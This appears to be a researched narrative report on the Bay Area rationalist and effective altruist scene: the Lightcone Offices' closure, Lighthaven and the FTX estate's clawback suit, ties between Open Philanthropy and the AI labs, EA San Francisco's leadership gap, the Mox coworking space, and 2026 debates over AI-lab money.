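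Both men thought the offices had made the problem worse. Pace had increasingly let people in because of their good standing in the movement, and one sign of that was a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. An FTX grant could therefore help someone get into an office that FTX partly funded. Habryka wrote that Lightcone and Constellation had created a social hierarchy in the Bay Area that had little to do with what he cared about. He had given in to pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people, which he thought was probably "a terrible mistake". Although he ran one of the two offices, he worried about being left out of the inner circle himself.

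A commenter who had been a philosopher at Oxford in the movement's early days objected to Pace's contrast between corrupted effective altruist projects and sounder rationalist ones such as MIRI and CFAR. The commenter wrote that effective altruists had paid for malaria nets and campaigned for farm animals, while rationalists had little to show as a group. The commenter added that if Habryka was right that warnings about AI had mostly sped it up, rationalists deserved much of the blame because they had given most of those warnings. This is a fair reply to Pace, but it doesn't answer Habryka's doubts about the labs, since he also blamed his own side and thought much of his own work might have been harmful.

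### How much of this was due to FTX?

Habryka wrote his longest list of doubts in October 2022, before the bankruptcy. It included his complaints about recruitment, inner circles and safety-minded people speeding up AI. He also wondered whether he just disliked how professional his surroundings had become and was inventing grander reasons. In January he said the collapse had given a "substantial boost" to a loss of trust that was already under way.

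Some of Pace's reasons were unrelated to FTX. Running two sites would take too much of his time, because he felt he had to spend at least a fifth of his week in a place to know how it was doing. It was also hard to experiment with an office once people depended on it. Few new projects had come out of the office, except among people who already had a long history together.

Neither man mentioned that money was short. Habryka later wrote on the EA Forum that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. FTX had been paying for much of the offices' work, so after the collapse Lightcone would have struggled to find another $1.4 million a year even if its leaders had never changed their minds. The collapse also strengthened the doubts they already had.

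The organisations in the offices stayed together after the closure, and the main change for them was probably a new landlord. A commenter reported that they had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone, and asked Habryka what the closure was then meant to achieve. FAR AI later ran a shared AI safety office in Berkeley called FAR Labs.

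### The hotel

Lightcone completed its purchase of the Rose Garden Inn on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX went bankrupt. It paid $16.5 million for the run-down property, which had about 20,000 square feet indoors. A company belonging to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, lent Lightcone about $20 million for the purchase and part of the building work, with interest of $1 million a year.

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for donations, Habryka (2024) put the cost of renovating the large Berkeley hotel at about $6 million. He wrote that FTX had never given money directly for the hotel but had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so he had not planned for it to cover its own costs. Elsewhere he said that without FTX nobody would have been willing to take such a risk.

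The hotel, now called Lighthaven, brought in about $1.8 million in 2024 and cost $2.6 million to run, including interest. Habryka expected it to break even in 2025.

A LessWrong reader later asked why a team that had feared its office was harmful had gone on to build what looked like a more expensive version. Habryka answered that Lighthaven charges for most things, so people have less reason to flatter its owners. Lighthaven had 10 to 20 permanent residents, including his own team, while more than 100 people had had lasting access to the offices. It also brought in outsiders from neighbouring communities. When Pace closed the offices, he had described something similar, an "ongoing festival" of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office attached. These differences address the complaints about status better than the complaints about AI. Lightcone still wanted to serve the AI safety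 community, and by late 2024 Habryka was calling Lightcone responsible for that community's overall effectiveness.

### The estate's lawsuit

On 13 May 2024 FTX Trading, Alameda and three related companies sued CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation in the Delaware bankruptcy court, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). CFAR was a defendant because Lightcone was legally one of its projects. The main claim was for "fraudulent transfer", which allows a bankrupt company's estate to recover certain payments made before the bankruptcy, so that creditors can share the money. The recipient need not have committed fraud, and a charity may have to repay a grant even if it has already spent the money on the work it promised.

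The Guardian wrote about the suit in an article on Manifest, a forecasting conference at Lighthaven. In the headline, the newspaper said that Bankman-Fried had funded a group "with racist ties" and that FTX wanted $5 million back. A blogger who defended the conference called the article a smear full of factual errors, one of which the newspaper had corrected.

Habryka replied on the EA Forum that Lightcone did not have $5 million of FTX's money. About $4 million was grants that Lightcone had spent or committed. The other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had put down during the hotel purchase and was due to get back just as it collapsed. Habryka said the title company still held the deposit and had been unable to reach anyone at FTX. One commenter found it strange that the deposit was still there so long afterwards, and Habryka said it confused him too.

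Another commenter warned that both sides had legal reasons to slant their accounts, the estate by linking FTX to a valuable hotel and Lightcone by denying the link. Tallinn's loan paid for the hotel, so FTX did not buy it. But the estate alleged that the FTX Foundation had discussed the purchase with CFAR throughout 2022, which fits the deposit and Habryka's own account of FTX's encouragement.

Some readers were more interested in why Lightcone had kept the grants than in the hotel. Habryka had often criticised effective altruism's role in the FTX disaster, and the two branches of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity, had paid the estate as much as they had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka answered that Lightcone had nothing left to return. He had asked its two main remaining funders for money to repay creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose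 main donor is Tallinn, gave barely enough to cover existing debts. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000, which Habryka called a large fraction of Lightcone's assets. The estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

He also admitted ignoring some of the estate's messages in 2023. Every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, but he had come to think this was "kind of a mistake". When he said that bankruptcy law treated charities unfairly, a commenter disagreed, arguing that Lightcone had at least got some charitable work out of the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing. The commenter added that all the transfers had taken place within about seven months in 2022, and that a rule protecting such gifts would encourage failing companies to give away what they owed.

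According to Habryka's 2024 appeal, Lightcone paid $1.7 million to settle the case, more than twice its first offer and a little over 40% of the FTX grants. Legal fees took about another 15%. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation advanced the settlement money. In return, Lightcone would receive only half of what the fund recommended for it until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million.

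Lightcone was a very small target for the trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors. The trust also sought $1.15 billion from a Bitcoin mining company but dropped that claim in June 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026). The case against Lightcone still took up most of Habryka's energy for a year and delayed his plans for a new research institute in Berkeley.

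Lightcone had lost another large funder by then. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, would no longer fund projects that involved building the rationalist community. Habryka attributed this to the risk to Moskovitz's reputation. Rufus Pollock guessed in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* that the FTX collapse had led to this caution, but he gave no evidence, and Habryka did not make that link. Lightcone's yearly budget fell from about $8 million to $3 million. Two of the donors who kept it going in 2023, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, had made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, and each gave $1 million.

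## What became of the local groups as the AI labs grew?

Some of the lab leaders whom Oliver Habryka doubted when he closed the Lightcone Offices had lived with other prominent effective altruists or married them. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

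Open Philanthropy thought some of this closeness would help it talk productively with OpenAI, since it and OpenAI were both in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other. It also wanted a say in safety at a lab that might become extraordinarily important, which could have justified the grant without any family tie. But it had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. In August 2017, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and took down most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

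The Amodeis later left OpenAI and in 2021 helped found Anthropic, also in San Francisco. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, also went to work there. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, lists further ties. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and many early and senior employees had called themselves effective altruists or worked for EA organisations. Zachary Robinson, who runs CEA, sat on the trust that can in theory exercise significant control over the company.

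### A group without an organiser

In January 2026 the lead organiser of EA San Francisco was about to leave for a policy job in Washington and warned that the group would probably go dormant unless somebody took over. The appeal, *EA San Francisco Needs a New Lead Organizer* (2026), opened by asking why anyone should run an EA group when effective altruists had turned their attention from the movement itself to AI safety alone.

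The organiser replied in part that AI safety groups wanted to look respectable and would avoid subjects such as the welfare of AI systems, the governance of space and utilitarian philosophy. An EA group could discuss those subjects. It could also introduce people from animal welfare, global health, AI safety and the rationalist community to each other. People tend to copy their friends, so spending time with honest, altruistic people who cared about the scale of a problem might make others more like them.

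Many Anthropic employees and a few from OpenAI came to meetings in San Francisco, although the organiser had made little effort to attract them. They were rich enough to give away large sums and could also move into safety work at their own companies. The organiser thought winning over a single start-up founder would be valuable too.

The same city made it hard to keep an audience. On any evening, an effective altruist could instead go to a robot boxing match, a dinner at a group house or a meetup for readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Few people came to both AI safety talks and animal welfare talks, so the group had trouble building up regulars. This counts against the hope that people from different causes would mix and collaborate at its events.

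The organiser tried to make the job sound easy. In the smallest version, which would take about an hour a week, the new leader would send one invitation a month and eat a takeaway lunch with whoever came to Salesforce Park, a rooftop garden downtown. The fuller version would take five or six hours a week, with an event every weekend that alternated between lunch and either a researcher's talk or a workshop on assigned readings, though one commenter suggested a full-time position instead.

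Another commenter asked why no one was ready to take over. The organiser replied that plenty of people could have done it, but they already had friends in the movement and felt no pressure to keep a public group running. Raymond Arnold had given a similar explanation for Berkeley's lack of meetups in 2018. The organiser added that people everywhere are less willing than one would expect to do somewhat demanding work for a public good.

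### The group after January

EA San Francisco stayed active. On 10 March members gave short talks on "Cause X", the movement's name for an important problem it may have overlooked, and ranked the proposals. According to Effective Altruism SF's *Welcome to April*, the top-ranked proposal concerned the Jones Act, a law that requires goods shipped between American ports to travel on American ships. Other talks covered digital sentience, pronatalism and benevolent authoritarianism. The departing organiser had wanted to protect neglected subjects of this sort. The group also asked readers to refer friends who found their work meaningless for a one-to-one chat, hoping to steer professionals "towards impact in this high-leverage city".

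Effective Altruism SF held a coworking day in May 2026. Its *Welcome to May* (2026) quoted an essay whose writer called San Francisco the coming "capital of the world" and thought the movement was missing its chance to influence the people there. *Welcome to June* (2026) reported that the group was by then paying for most of the coffees where newer members could ask experienced ones questions. The group also invited members to phone voters for Alex Bores, a New York candidate it backed because he favoured regulating AI.

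About 30 people came to a newcomers' meetup on 10 June. People at a coworking day worked on AI safety, animal welfare, alternative proteins and wildfire risk, a wider mix than the January complaint about separate audiences would suggest. But Effective Altruism SF's *Welcome to July* promoted three upcoming events as its main programme, all about AI: a protest, a hackathon and a careers fair. It also listed "adjacent" events run by others, including several on animals.

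Jen Ba hosted the group's own events on Effective Altruism SF's calendar for late May and June. In May, the movement's main website was still advertising for a *Lead Organiser* for EA San Francisco, so the group may have restarted without formally filling the post. In *AI Safety Career Fair and Builders Summit SF Retrospective*, the fair's organiser wrote "I am a bottleneck", since one person could make only so many introductions. The organiser compared sending professionals a page of career links to handing them a map of a foreign country and expecting them to find their way. The group had survived its change of leader, but it seemed to depend heavily on very few people.

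### What a newcomer could find

Newcomers to the wider community had a harder time. Philippon, Czynski and Screwtape, who had complained of an "entry problem", kept updating their 2024 list, *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay Area June 2025*. Screwtape explained in the comments that one cause was the loss of the website that used to list the groups. It had passed to a new owner, who apparently forgot to renew its address. Screwtape bought the address and put up a copy of the new list. Czynski then went through the old public calendars and found that REACH's was defunct, another was blank and the EA one had probably moved to Luma, an events site.

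The updated index still listed Thursday dinners for rationalists in Berkeley, a Tuesday reading group at Lighthaven, a LessWrong meetup in San Francisco on the first Saturday of each month, and a choir that rehearsed near North Oakland. For effective altruism, it mostly sent people to ES and Vaidehi's guide and the regional group's website. For AI safety, it named FAR Labs and Constellation but said that most events in the field were not public, and advised readers to get to know someone. Newcomers had faced the same difficulty when Sarah Spikes opened REACH.

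The South Bay had fared worst. In 2018 it had the regular EA meetups while Berkeley had none. In 2026 a resident who read *EA San Francisco Needs a New Lead Organizer* asked why there was no active group there, and the organiser knew only of one that had met in perhaps 2022 or 2023. The organiser offered to help restart it and suggested bringing free food, choosing a topic, advertising, and inviting a few friends so that the first meeting would not be just two strangers. Rationalists in the area could still go to irregular weekend meetups at David Friedman's house in San Jose, which ran through dinner. SF Bay Area Effective Altruism promised to include South Bay events in its monthly newsletter.

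In San Francisco, by contrast, newcomers had many events to choose from, though the EA group ran few of them. Effective Altruism SF's calendar for late May and June listed two of its own events and eight that it labelled "Adjacent", including film nights, a conference on machine consciousness and a prediction-market festival. In January the organiser had counted such events as competition, but the group now advertised them. Larger gatherings also continued. EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* listed EAGxBerkeley for August 2026 and a San Francisco conference for March 2027.

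### Mox

Most of EA San Francisco's larger events took place at Mox, a coworking and event space on Mission Street. Austin Chen started it through Manifund, an organisation that raises and distributes money for charitable projects. Manifund's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), a proposal sent to Open Philanthropy that January, described two floors with room for 100 to 200 people. It praised Berkeley's venues but argued that the most advanced AI work happened across the bay. Anthropic, OpenAI and the venture capitalists were in San Francisco, as were many effective altruists who had not followed others to Berkeley.

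In *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF*, Austin Chen wondered why San Francisco had no hub. Chen wrote that leaders at Constellation, Lighthaven, FAR Labs and Open Philanthropy agreed that one made sense but hoped somebody else would build it. Chen warned that coworking spaces are poor businesses and that several similar ones had closed, including the Lightcone Offices. Chen also wrote that the most interesting work in the city might be happening inside the labs, whose staff didn't need another office. Mox opened in February 2025. Six weeks later, it had more than 40 members, had held 20 events and had enough money for about two more months.

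A year later Mox had 183 members and occupied all four floors of the building, about 40,000 square feet. It counted 377 events that year and 50 to 80 people on a typical coworking day. Its tenants and visiting programmes included AI safety start-ups and Sentient Futures, which works on animal welfare and sentience. EA San Francisco used the rooms for free, and local readers of Astral Codex Ten also met there.

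Mox raised $550,000 in 2025, about a third of the smallest yearly budget it had proposed, and got by on spending of roughly $1.2 million a year, or around $6,600 a member. The Lightcone Offices had cost about $10,000 a year for each person with access. Lightcone had paid for nearly everything from grants, while Mox charged most of its users. By early 2026, Mox took in around $100,000 a month and spent $130,000. It asked donors for $450,000 and had the money by mid-March, enough to cover the monthly gap of roughly $30,000 for fifteen months.

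Comments on Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF* show that Mox was still holding events in November 2026. Most of the commenters were tenants, guests or friends, so their praise is weak evidence of what people who tried the place and left thought of it. Joel Becker, who had run events there, disclosed living with Chen and with Rachel Shu, Mox's director. Becker had considered giving $20,000 to $40,000 to Mox or Manifund but held back because a gift might create a conflict of interest later. Becker also thought Mox was failing to do some obvious things, such as hosting happy hours with staff from the big labs, and wished Constellation would move to San Francisco. Chen agreed on both points but didn't expect Constellation to move soon. The team spent much of its time covering Mox's costs, partly by renting offices to ordinary tech start-ups.

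Mox had hoped to give lab employees somewhere to go on evenings and weekends. In a strategy note from spring 2026, a member of the Mox team wrote that it was "not doing a great job" of this. The building was large and fairly cheap, but it was in a run-down area and too far to walk to from many of the labs. Mox advertised that its members included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but didn't say how many. In the same note, the team asked, without deciding, whether a thriving San Francisco scene would bring lab staff and safety researchers together or build an "independent counterweight to labs", with protests and a separate research centre.

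### Lab money and the dispute of late 2026

By then the movement's critics were divided over the same choice. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the president, said EA-linked organisations were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher rules for AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) made nearly the opposite criticism, that the movement was too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

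Robinson answered the critics in an AFP report, which eNCA published in November as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said that equating effective altruism with AI safety would be false, and that global health had received much more money for years. AFP also reported that Dario Amodei, an important figure in the movement's early days, now distanced himself from it.

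Two weeks later, Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement had become an insular subculture built around the tech industry. He cited the 2025 grants of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave nearly $490 million of about $840 million to work on long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health. Robinson could still be right about the movement as a whole, because other donors give through GiveWell and elsewhere, but AFP printed no figures from him. Davis also noted that Manifund, Mox's parent, had recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, who was convicted of fraud in the FTX case.

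In October, Abi Olvera had defended the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), pointing to bednets, vaccines and cheaper housing. Olvera wrote that people who expect AI to kill everyone are a loud minority even within AI safety. AI safety now recruits people who care about AI but have no interest in effective altruism, so in practice it is becoming a separate movement. Olvera relied largely on acquaintances for this, but the departing San Francisco organiser had noticed the same shift. In San Francisco the separation had not gone far, since both movements used the same building and the EA group organised AI safety careers events.

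The argument about lab money became more urgent as Anthropic went public, at a valuation that Davis put at around $1.5 trillion. Torres (2026) had warned in September, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, that the sale would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post, describes how such gifts could change the movement without anyone intending it. Employees would tend to support evaluations and research compatible with Anthropic's continued operation, while groups that want the company to slow down or stop, such as PauseAI, would receive little. The post also raises the objection that Anthropic's thousands of employees may not give as a bloc.

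EA San Francisco's activities are some evidence against the idea that lab employees had made it timid. In November 2025, according to Mox, the group hosted a talk by Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American branch. In July 2026 it urged members to join a "Stop the AI Race" protest and to ask their representatives for a global pause on developing the most advanced AI, even though it relied on lab staff as an audience. But the group needed little money because Mox lent it rooms, and donors' preferences matter more to organisations that have to pay salaries and rent.

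Mox is one of those organisations. In *An incubator & community space in SF*, it listed about $300,000 in grants from Craig Falls and the EA Infrastructure Fund and $500,000 from Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later added $20,000. An anonymous donor offered to match another $100,000. Mox did not attribute any of this to lab employees. In the spring, Manifund had run an essay contest on how to manage "the coming torrent of funding" and how to build a flourishing EA and AI safety scene in San Francisco.
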